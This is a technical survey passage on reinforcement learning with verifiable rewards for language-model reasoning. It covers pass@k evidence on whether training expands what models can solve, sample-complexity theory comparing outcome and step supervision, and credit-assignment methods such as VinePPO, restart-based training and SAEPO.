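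In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. In a controlled run, they trained a 7B model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

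| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Another trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, while its starting model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to sample solutions it could already produce, but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, training on the written solutions of a stronger model raised pass@k at every $k$.

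The loss of coverage is less uniform than this conclusion implies. In a comparison of six algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, close to the starting model's 69.1%. On MATH, all six trained models slightly exceeded the starting model. The claim that the starting model already contains the trained model's solutions also rests partly on a measurement of the probability it assigned to the trained model's responses, which covered only two AIME problems with 16 responses each.

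One response to these findings was to train for longer. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes training a 1.5B model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep the model's outputs varied, the team periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. It also raised the upper clipping limit, an idea from *DAPO* that lets rare but useful tokens gain probability faster. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Both sides of the dispute expect pass@1 to rise, so these gains do not settle it.

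### Gains and losses behind the total

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that pass@256 can fall even when the policy has learned to solve new problems. A problem that the policy solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of practically 1. Further training on it cannot raise that score, but can leave the policy with fewer kinds of solution and make it stop solving other problems.

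They tracked 976 problems while training a 7B model. The starting model solved 711 of them within 256 attempts. After training, it had gained 38 problems and lost 152. Some of these changes are noise, because a problem with a constant low success rate can be solved in one batch of attempts and not in the next. If a problem has five successes across two equal batches, the chance that all five fall in the later batch is 3%. Three of the 38 gained problems had five or more right answers, compared with 32 of the 152 lost ones. With so many problems tested, chance could explain some of those three gains, but it could hardly explain the 32 losses.

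Chen and colleagues' stronger evidence for new successes comes from an experiment in which they updated the policy only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, which dynamic sampling discards. They gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group mean, so the update made the failed attempts less likely and moved probability towards other responses. On difficult tests, pass@256 rose above that of the starting model. However, the starting model could already solve some of the training problems. A model with a 5% success rate on a problem fails eight times in a row 66% of the time, yet almost certainly solves it within 256 attempts.

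They then developed a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 was 53.3% before training, 46.7% after GRPO and 63.3% with the new method. On three larger tests, the method's pass@256 stayed within half a point of the starting model's, so it mainly prevented losses there. It was also somewhat less reliable than GRPO, with a pass@1 of 37.1% on one olympiad-level test, compared with GRPO's 39.6%.

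Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined individual tokens. On 120 AIME problems, GRPO raised a 4B model's pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8% but left pass@256 almost unchanged, at 61.6% before training and 61.4% after. They then had the starting model write the solutions, using the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 and reached a pass@256 of 67.5%, which was significantly higher than the trained model's. Its lead over the starting model's pass@256 fell just short of statistical significance.

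Zhang, Lu and colleagues exaggerated the starting model's preferences directly, by sampling from its probabilities raised to the fourth power, and saw no consistent improvement on the AIME. Forcing the starting model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait" at fixed kinds of position cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Training has evidently taught the model where particular choices help, rather than merely exaggerating its existing preferences. However, the combined system uses both models at every token, so it does not show that the trained model alone can solve more problems.

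In 2026, the clearest expansions of what models could solve came from tasks other than short-answer mathematics. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a 27B model to write formal specifications of programs. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3% of the problems after reinforcement learning, up from 85.7% before it. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed 1 that the starting model solved. It also solved more problems in 8 attempts than the starting model did in 256. However, its lead narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) likewise reports that agents trained with three different algorithms stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that repeated interaction with an environment might overcome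 the limits they saw.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on how much training the model has already had. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on models partway through pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. A model with little training has more room to improve at any $k$.

Studies of the models' internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that appeared only later in training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since they measure different things.

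### What success within k attempts can show

Many of the differences in this dispute are small. In *What Broke & Why*, training a 14B model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On the other side, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), one model's pass@256 on the 2024 AIME was 50.0% with a curriculum and 46.7% without one. On a 30-problem exam, the pass@64 drop and the pass@256 gain each amount to one problem.

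*Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that right answers can also come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing has a 23% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. To check for luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to problems with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On a filtered set of AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Luck therefore does not explain most of the starting models' coverage in these samples. Tests of programs and formal specifications are harder to pass by guessing.

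A model that fails all $k$ attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, a model fails 256 times in a row about 8% of the time, and with a 0.1% chance, about 77% of the time. Such rare successes can still turn up over many epochs of training, which can then make them common. In principle, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve everything. Whether a solution is "new" therefore depends on how many attempts the starting model gets.

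It also depends on whether one counts steps or whole solutions. In the chain task, the untrained model already prefers forward steps to backward ones, and training only strengthens that preference. But if each step is right half the time, a full walk along a 100-link chain has a probability of about 1 in $10^{30}$, too low for any realistic number of attempts to produce one before training. If each step is right 99% of the time, the probability is 37%.

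## 2025–2026: What theory says about learning from outcomes alone

Experiments can't easily show whether outcome rewards are inherently harder to learn from than step rewards, because a gap between two trained models can come from the algorithm, the labels or the starting model. Theorists remove these influences by studying how many more rollouts the best possible learner needs when it sees only the total reward of each rollout instead of the reward of each step. Papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that it sometimes needs a modest multiple as many and sometimes exponentially many.

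### Steps, totals and coverage

The horizon $H$ is the number of decisions in a rollout. At decision $h$, the policy is in state $s_h$, takes action $a_h$ and receives a reward $r_h$. The outcome is the total reward, $R = r_1 + \dots + r_H$. The learner observes every $r_h$ under step supervision but only $R$ under outcome supervision. In both cases it has to find a policy whose expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

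For example, suppose a policy sets a row of 20 switches, turning one on or off at each step, and the state is only the position in the row. The switches have $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible combinations.

When the rollouts come from a fixed dataset, much depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent what a new policy would do. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the data, $\pi$ the new policy, and $d$ the probability that a policy visits a given state and action or writes a given rollout $\tau$. There are two measures:

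$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_h \sup_{s_h,\,a_h} \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}} = \sup_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\mu}(\tau)}.$$

State-action coverage, $C_{\text{sa}}$, compares the policies $\pi$ and $\mu$ on single decisions, and trajectory coverage, $C_{\text{traj}}$, compares them on complete rollouts. Lower values are better. Suppose $\mu$, which generates the data, sets each of 20 switches by a coin flip, and $\pi$ always uses one particular combination. Each setting that $\pi$ uses appears in half of the data, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2. The complete combination appears on average once in $2^{20}$ rollouts, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is 1,048,576.

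Jia and colleagues proved in 2025 that state-action coverage is enough for outcome supervision when the outcome is a sum of per-step rewards. This is surprising because each outcome is assigned to a complete rollout, which suggests that trajectory coverage would be needed.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i, a_h^i) - R^i \Big)^2,$$

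where $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of candidate reward functions and $n$ is the number of rollouts. The learner makes this fit on half of the data, uses it to fill in step rewards for the other half, and passes the result to any ordinary algorithm that expects step rewards.

If each switch adds a fixed amount to the total, the only unknowns are a base value and the effects of the 20 switches. Without noise, 21 rollouts can determine them all, for example one with every switch off and 20 that each turn on a different switch. A learner that sees step rewards needs just two rollouts, one with every switch off and one with every switch on. Learning from totals alone therefore takes about ten times as many rollouts here, but far fewer than a million.

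The general theorem bounds the error in predicting a policy's expected total. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every policy $\pi$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the true expected total, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the prediction from the fitted rewards, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. To keep the error fixed, $n$ must grow as $H^3$, so doubling the length of the task requires eight times as many rollouts.

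The theorem assumes that totals lie between 0 and 1, that one policy produced all the rollouts independently, and that $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward function. It also assumes the Markov property, meaning that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. To find a near-best policy, the basic method needs data with good coverage of every policy it might choose. A pessimistic version, which discounts estimates where data are thin, needs good coverage of only the best policy.

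The result is surprising because errors in the fitted step rewards could cancel. Suppose the fitted reward is 0.3 too high for one opening and 0.3 too low for the ending that followed it. The total is right, but a new policy could combine that opening with a different ending, and the errors might no longer cancel.

The Markov property limits how far errors in step rewards can cancel out in the total. If many openings lead to the same state, the data policy continues from there without regard to how it arrived, so the data contain all combinations of those openings and the endings that follow. If the error is +0.3 for one opening and −0.3 for another, the same ending cannot cancel both, and some totals will be wrong. A model that fits the totals well must therefore have nearly the same error for every opening that leads to a given state. A constant amount of reward can still be shifted from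 one step to another, but this does not change any policy's total.

### When the state is a text

The two kinds of coverage are equal for a language model because its state includes all the text so far. The last state and the last token together are the complete response, so at the last token $C_{\text{sa}}$ compares complete responses, just as $C_{\text{traj}}$ does, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ can never exceed $C_{\text{traj}}$. This follows directly from the definitions, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge it in their analysis of DPO, a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model.

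If a new policy makes each token in a 1,000-token response 1% more probable, the ratio for that response is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. For a 23,000-token trace, it is about $10^{99}$.

The proof's main tool also no longer applies, because each prefix can arise in only one way, and openings and endings no longer mix. This does not prove that outcomes are worse than step rewards for text, because even a learner that sees every step reward needs at least about $C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts in the worst case. The comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but neither guarantee is useful in practice.

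Grouping equivalent prefixes into one state could restore the guarantee. In the egg problem, one solution might write "60 − 12 = 48" and another "48 eggs are left after the breakages". These prefixes can count as the same state if the rest of the solution depends only on having 48 eggs and boxes of 6. But a real model's next words also depend on its earlier wording, so the grouping is at best approximate, and the learner would have to discover it.

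### Learning by exploration

GRPO learns from new rollouts that the policy keeps producing, not from a fixed dataset. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) analysed this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They replace coverage with coverability, $C_{\text{cov}}$, the best coverage that any single distribution of data could provide for all the policies under consideration. It is 2 for the switches, because setting each one by a coin flip covers every combination equally well.

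Their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rollouts, ignoring logarithms. Totals again lie between 0 and 1, and $d$ is roughly the number of parameters in the learner's reward and value functions. A comparable algorithm with step rewards needs fewer rollouts by a factor of about $H$.

The guarantee requires function classes that contain close approximations of the true rewards and of the best policy's values. The classes must also be "complete", meaning they can represent the sum of any candidate reward and any candidate value of the next state.

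The learner has to choose its rewards and values together. Chen and colleagues show why with a two-step example in which only the second action matters. There are two candidate explanations of the rewards:

| Explanation | First step | Second step, option A | Second step, option B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

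A learner that has only tried B sees a total of 0.39, which fits both explanations. If it settles on the false one, B looks better than A, so it keeps choosing B and never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake. The algorithm avoids this through optimism. Among explanations that fit the data equally well, it prefers the one that predicts the highest achievable total. Here that is the true explanation, so the algorithm tries A.

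A simpler version of the algorithm applies when each action fully determines the next state, as when a model appends a token. This version needs neither a separate reward function nor completeness. But coverability is still an obstacle for text, because $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at least $N$ if the policies under consideration include one for each of $N$ different responses.

### Two steps that hide a direction

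Chen and colleagues also constructed a problem with only two steps in which outcome supervision is exponentially worse. The learner must find a secret direction $v$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, out of a list of candidates that grows exponentially with $d$. It guesses a direction $a$ at the first step, and the rewards for the two steps are

$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big[\max(0,\, \langle a,v\rangle - b) + \langle a,v\rangle + 1\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\big[1 - \langle a,v\rangle\big].$$

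The inner product $\langle a,v\rangle$ is 1 for a right guess and at most $b$ for any other candidate. Each step reward thus shows how close the guess is, as in a game of "warmer" and "colder". In the total, the hints cancel:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \max(0,\, \langle a,v\rangle - b).$$

Every wrong guess has an expected total reward of 2/3, however close it is to the right one, and only the right guess has a higher expected total. With step rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts are enough. A learner that sees only the total reward can do little better than try the candidates one by one, so the number of rollouts it needs grows exponentially with $d$. For $d = 100$ and $b = 2/3$, the construction allows about 640 million candidates, while $d^2$ is 10,000.

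This is consistent with the guarantee for exploration. Different policies can guess different candidates, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ equals the number of candidates and the bound in the guarantee is exponentially large too. Step rewards let the learner get around poor coverability, which it cannot do when it sees only their total.

### The price of a total

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determined how many rollouts a fixed dataset needs for learning from outcomes alone when the outcome is a sum of step rewards. Each step can earn up to 1, so the total can reach $H$. Their algorithm needs about $H^4 C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts, where $C_{\text{sa}}$ refers only to the best policy. They also proved that for some problems with $C_{\text{sa}} \le 2$, every algorithm needs at least about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$.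 The upper and lower bounds therefore depend on $H$ and $\varepsilon$ in the same way, apart from logarithmic factors.

With totals rescaled to between 0 and 1, as in the other papers, $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ becomes $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. A rough calculation explains this rate. Suppose the outcome is 0 or 1, and each switch slightly changes the chance of a 1. With $n$ coin-flip rollouts, the estimated effect of a switch has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The learner will often choose wrongly when the true effect is smaller than this, so over $H$ switches it can lose about $H/\sqrt{n}$. Keeping the loss below $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts, or 40,000 for 20 switches and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

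For step rewards, the corresponding worst-case lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ on the original scale. Ren and Xie conclude that replacing the step rewards with one total multiplies the worst-case number of samples needed by $H$. This factor is 20 for the switches, but it would be 23,000 for an average DeepSeek-R1 trace on a hard competition if every token counted as a step.

Jia and colleagues had suggested that any observed advantage of step supervision probably comes from limitations of the algorithms, because the two kinds of supervision are equally difficult "up to polynomial factors". But a factor of $H$ is polynomial, and it would noticeably increase what a developer pays for rollouts.

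### When every step must succeed

The cost changes completely if the steps multiply instead of adding. In the all-success problem, each step earns 1 or 0, and the outcome is the product, so a single failure makes it 0. Ren and Xie proved that for some problems of this kind, any learner with $n$ outcome-labelled rollouts has an expected shortfall of at least

$$\tfrac14\left(1 - n\,2^{1-H}\right).$$

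To bring the shortfall below 1/8, the learner needs more than $2^{H-2}$ rollouts.

Suppose that exactly one combination of the 20 switches opens a lock. A coin-flip rollout has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of opening it, and every failure looks the same, whether one switch is wrong or all of them are. By the theorem, the learner needs more than 262,144 rollouts. If it could see whether each switch was right, it would need only one rollout to learn which switches to flip.

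$C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2 in this problem, just as it was when the effects of the switches added up, so good coverage of single decisions does not help by itself. The sum gave partial credit, because changing one switch changed the outcome however the others were set, whereas in a product changing a switch matters only when the other 19 are right.

Ren and Xie measure this loss of information by dividing the difference between two sets of step rewards by the difference between the outcomes they predict. For two possible locks whose combinations differ in one switch, the step rewards differ in every rollout, but the outcomes differ for only two of the 1,048,576 combinations, so the ratio is 524,288. For rules between these extremes, Ren and Xie prove that a polynomial number of rollouts is enough if this ratio and a similar one for value estimates stay small and the way the steps combine meets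 some conditions.

### Limits that grow with the length of the chain

Two other works from 2026 derive limits from the length of a reasoning chain. These limits concern how well a learner can judge steps or solutions, rather than how well it can find a good policy.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, treats a solution as a series of abstract states, such as "on track" and "off track", and asks how many outcomes it takes to tell a good version of step $t$ from a bad one. Each later step blurs the difference, so that at most a share $\eta$ of it survives. The required number of outcomes is at least

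$$n \ge \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta^2$ measures the difference between the two versions right after the step, and $\alpha$ is the allowed total error. With $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million outcomes, a learner can judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end if $\eta$ is 0.9, but only about 32 if $\eta$ is 0.7.

If a solution has a 5% chance of switching between on track and off track at each step, then $\eta = 0.9^2 = 0.81$. Being on track now instead of off track raises the chance of being on track 10 steps later by 35 percentage points, but raises the chance 50 steps later by only half a point.

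The decay depends on the policy as well as the task. In this example, a policy that never breaks a sound solution or repairs a broken one has $\eta = 1$, and its outcomes remain informative at any distance. The limit does not depend on the number of tokens as such. In the egg problem, the misreading lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.1 however many words follow, so a few dozen outcomes would reveal it.

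The bound also counts only the information in the final outcomes. A learner that recognizes the intermediate states could estimate the 5% switching rate from every step of every rollout, then use that rate to calculate the effect of an early step. Training a value model on its own later predictions is meant to do roughly this, and it depends on the model recognizing equivalent states in different texts.

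Emadi attributes the contrast with Jia and colleagues' theorem to coverage that worsens exponentially with length. That is true of complete texts, but in the two-state example every state and move keeps occurring at a steady rate, so coverage stays bounded while the signal fades. A more general explanation is that the two theorems measure different things. A step that changes the chance of success by half a percentage point is hard to judge, but misjudging it lowers that chance by only half a point if the rest of the policy stays the same. The loss becomes serious when the step would matter much more under a better policy. In the lock example, setting the first switch correctly raises a coin-flipping policy's chance of success by only about 1 in 500,000, but a policy that sets all the other switches correctly fails without it.

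*The Critical Horizon* also argues that sampling more rollouts from the same point soon stops helping because their outcomes are correlated, but this limit would not apply to an ordinary GRPO group. By the paper's formula, 500 rollouts with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth only about 5 independent ones. The formula uses the correlation that remains once the starting point is fixed, which is zero when a fixed policy samples its rollouts independently, as in ordinary GRPO. The limit would apply to methods that make rollouts depend on one another.

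Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), gives a much milder limit. It concludes that training a verifier with outcome supervision requires about $n/\ln n$ times as many labelled solutions as training it with step supervision, where $n$ is now the number of steps. The ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The claim applies when different generators can produce the same answers through different intermediate steps, which is plausible for language models.

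The two bounds in the theorem do not support this ratio, however. With $T$ training examples and a constant $D$ that depends on the generators, they are

$$\text{error with step labels} \le \frac{D\,n \ln(T/n)}{T}, \qquad \text{error with outcomes} \ge \frac{D\,n \ln T}{T}.$$

Both bounds contain the same factor $n$ and differ only in their logarithms. For 20 steps and a million examples, the second bound is 1.3 times the first, not 6.7 times. The thesis also reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on MATH, where solutions averaged about 14 steps. This measurement is better evidence for a moderate gap than the theorem is.

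Even if the formula is right, it only counts solutions, and step supervision would still need more human labels. Labelling every step of a 20-step solution takes 20 judgments, so a 6.7-fold saving in solutions would mean about three times as many labels as outcome supervision.

### What a pretrained model can satisfy

The table puts the main results on a common scale, with totals between 0 and 1 and logarithms left out.

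| Work | Problem | Rollouts with step rewards | Rollouts with outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and Xie | fixed data, outcome is a sum | at least $H/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case | about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Ren and Xie | lock with 20 switches | 1 | more than 262,144 |
| Chen and colleagues | exploration, outcome is a sum | about $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | about $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
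| Chen and colleagues | hidden direction, two steps | about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | exponential in $d$ |

"No harder" and "exponentially harder" can describe the same problem. If the state in the lock problem records every earlier setting, the outcome depends only on the last state and action, so it can be written as a sum of rewards in which all but the last are zero. The theorem of Jia and colleagues then applies, but recording the settings raises the coverage coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ from 2 to 1,048,576, so the difficulty now comes from the coverage instead of the reward. The favourable results need both an outcome that is a sum of rewards and states that many different rollouts share.

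Mathematics with a final-answer reward satisfies the first condition only trivially, because all the reward comes at the last token. A learner that sees every step reward therefore has no more information than one that sees the total. The claim that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision does not cover human step labels, because they do not add up to the outcome. As Ren and Xie note, the all-success problem is a closer match. It is still an approximation, because a solution can recover from a mistake or reach the right answer by luck.

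The exponential lower bound assumes data from a policy no better than chance, and a pretrained model is usually much better than that. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 95%, the chance of getting all 20 steps right rises from about one in a million to 36%.

The definition of coverage leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and consider a policy that writes only the model's correct solutions, in their original proportions. This policy always succeeds, and each correct solution is $1/p$ times as likely as before, so both kinds of coverage equal $1/p$. For $p = 10\%$, coverage is 10, however long the solutions are. A language model can therefore cover one good policy well, even though it can't cover every possible policy well. On a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts, $1/p$ is a million, as in the lock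 example.

This calculation concerns problems the model has practised on. To do better on new problems, the model must generalize, which the theorems handle by assuming that the learner's function classes contain the true rewards and values. A large network may come close to meeting this assumption, but nobody can check that directly, and completeness is even harder to justify.

The theorems also address how much data a learner needs, but not how much computation. They assume the learner can find the best fit among all its candidate functions, whereas GRPO takes small gradient steps from the model's starting point. The analysis of walking along a chain showed that such steps can stall for an exponentially long time even when the gradients are exact.

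## 2024–2026: Dividing one reward among many steps

Since 2024, many researchers have tried to learn more from each rollout by dividing its reward among the steps. GRPO gives every step the same credit, which goes wrong in two typical ways. Suppose a policy solves a ten-step problem in half of its attempts (all values here are invented). In the first attempt below, it writes nine correct steps and makes an error in the tenth. In the second, it makes an error in step 4, corrects it in step 5 and reaches the right answer.

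| Attempt | Steps | Value before and after | Change in value | Uniform weight on each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 1–9 (sound) | 0.50 → 0.95 | +0.45 | −0.50 |
| Fails | 10 (error) | 0.95 → 0 | −0.95 | −0.50 |
| Succeeds | 1–3 (sound) | 0.50 → 0.65 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| Succeeds | 4 (blunder) | 0.65 → 0.15 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Succeeds | 5 (repair) | 0.15 → 0.70 | +0.55 | +0.50 |
| Succeeds | 6–10 (sound) | 0.70 → 1 | +0.30 | +0.50 |

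Uniform credit penalizes nine sound steps in the first attempt and rewards the blunder in the second. The steps' advantages, which are the changes in value, instead penalize the error and the blunder. As in the egg problem, the advantages in each attempt add up to the final reward minus the starting value: 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for the first and 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 for the second.

Both ways of giving credit lead to the same update on average. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, prove that the gradient of the success rate $p$ is

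$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1})\big)\,g_t\Big],$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the value after step $t$ and $g_t$ is the direction that makes step $t$ more probable. Over all possible endings, $R$ averages to $V(s_t)$, and $V(s_{t-1})$ is a baseline that depends only on earlier text, so neither replacement changes the expected update. Exact step credit therefore gives training the same goal as uniform credit, with less noise. Sampling more rollouts also reduces noise, so the two compete for the same computing budget. Estimated step credit carries an extra risk, because systematic errors in the estimates can change the goal.

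### Fresh continuations

VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces PPO's value model with sampled continuations. It samples $K$ completions from the policy at each of several intermediate points in a rollout and uses the fraction with correct answers as that point's value. Math-Shepherd used the same kind of noisy estimate to label steps, but VinePPO's estimates come from the current policy, so they can't become outdated.

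In a 2026 survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang gives VinePPO's advantage for step $t$ as $R - \hat V(s_{t-1})$, the final reward minus the estimated value before the step. This removes the influence of earlier steps but not the luck of later ones, so the blunder in the second attempt above would still get 1 − 0.65 = +0.35. Subtracting the value before the step from the value after it gives −0.50, but that result contains the sampling errors of two estimates.

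According to Zhang, VinePPO did better than PPO with a learned value model in its own tests on GSM8K and MATH. The computation it needs grows quickly with the length of the trace. With nine continuations at every token, a trace of 23,000 tokens would need 207,000 continuations, or about 2.4 billion tokens. Sampling continuations only between steps takes far less computation.

Continuing from saved text also doesn't restore the exact state of the original run. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens, and recomputing them from the text can give slightly different numbers. Zhang cites Matteson (2026), which shows that these differences can add noise to token-level credit. A developer can measure the noise by repeatedly running branches that should be identical.

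### Restarting from a mistake

Sampling from every intermediate point spends most of its effort on steps that hardly matter. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, restart from a single point in a failed attempt and train on the new endings. For each question, their method does the following:

1. Sample attempts until one fails, and set the failed one aside.
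2. Complete an ordinary group of four attempts from the question.
3. Cut the failed attempt before one of its steps and sample four new endings from there.
4. Compute GRPO advantages separately within each group, and update only the new text in the restarted one.

RRPO picks the restart point at random, while in SRPO the model rereads its failed attempt and identifies the first wrong step. The prompt states that the final answer is wrong, but the model gets no step label or reference solution. Credit is still uniform within each new ending, but the shared opening, which the model believes is correct, is not penalized.

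A theorem supports choosing the restart point carefully. Suppose a share $p$ of the states a policy visits offer an action that is better than its usual behavior by at least some fixed margin. A learner that can recognize these states needs only a fraction $p^2$ of the samples that a learner restarting at random needs for one update, and its guaranteed improvement is larger by a factor of about $1/p$. If $p$ is 10%, it needs a hundredth of the samples and, with the theorem's constants, its guaranteed improvement is five times as large. However, the theorem assumes that the learner recognizes these states perfectly, and the required number of samples grows with the number of possible actions, which is enormous when an action is a whole reasoning step.

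Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad problems, with three random seeds and eight rollouts per question. SRPO had the best result on seven of ten benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and on six for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The table gives some of the Qwen results.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | RRPO (random restart) | SRPO (self-located restart) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
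| StrategyQA | 71.4% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 74.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8% | 66.1% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Materials science | 30.0% | 29.4% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| Physics | 26.6% | 26.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |

None of the methods improved accuracy on olympiad problems, the only kind in the training set. If SRPO worked by teaching the model which mathematical steps to avoid, the improvement should have appeared there first. The large gains on science and common sense may partly come from something else, such as better use of the prompt's step-by-step format. On three of the five tests, random restarts produced most of the improvement. Their results were less reliable for OLMo, whose CommonsenseQA score averaged 56.9% with a standard deviation of 25.7 points across seeds.

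In a separate experiment on programming problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO. The test reused the training problems with different unit tests, so this shows faster learning on familiar problems. SRPO also took 1.5 times as long as GRPO to train for the same number of steps, because the second group has to wait for the first. If "faster" refers to training steps, SRPO was 1.3 to 2 times faster in actual time.

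The same experiment showed how well the model finds its own mistakes. About half of the restart points were at or before the first error, as judged by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. From these points, at least one of four new endings succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the restart point came after the error. The model learned nothing from most restarted groups, because all four endings had the same outcome, usually failure. Outcomes were identical in 65% to 88% of restarted groups, compared with 31% to 66% of ordinary groups. The share for restarted groups fell during training as the model got better at recovering.

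### Signals from inside the model

Zhao and colleagues estimate each step's credit without sampling extra text. Their method, SAEPO, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity at each token as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. The dictionary for their smallest model has 65,536 features, and about eight are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as volume or coordinate systems.

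For each token, SAEPO looks for tokens with similar features in the other rollouts on the same question. Let $m^+_t$ be the token's average similarity to the right rollouts and $m^-_t$ its average similarity to the wrong ones. The score of the token is

$$S_t = \frac{2\min(n_+,n_-)}{G}\,\big(m^+_t - m^-_t\big),$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of right and wrong rollouts in a group of $G$. The first factor reduces the score when a group is lopsided. With two right rollouts out of eight, it is 0.5. SAEPO standardizes the scores across the batch, doubles them and adds them to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

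| Model | Mathematics, GRPO | Mathematics, with SAEPO | Code, GRPO | Code, with SAEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.6% | 38.7% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 50.0% | 12.1% | 17.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 35.3% | 41.9% | 8.3% | 10.3% |

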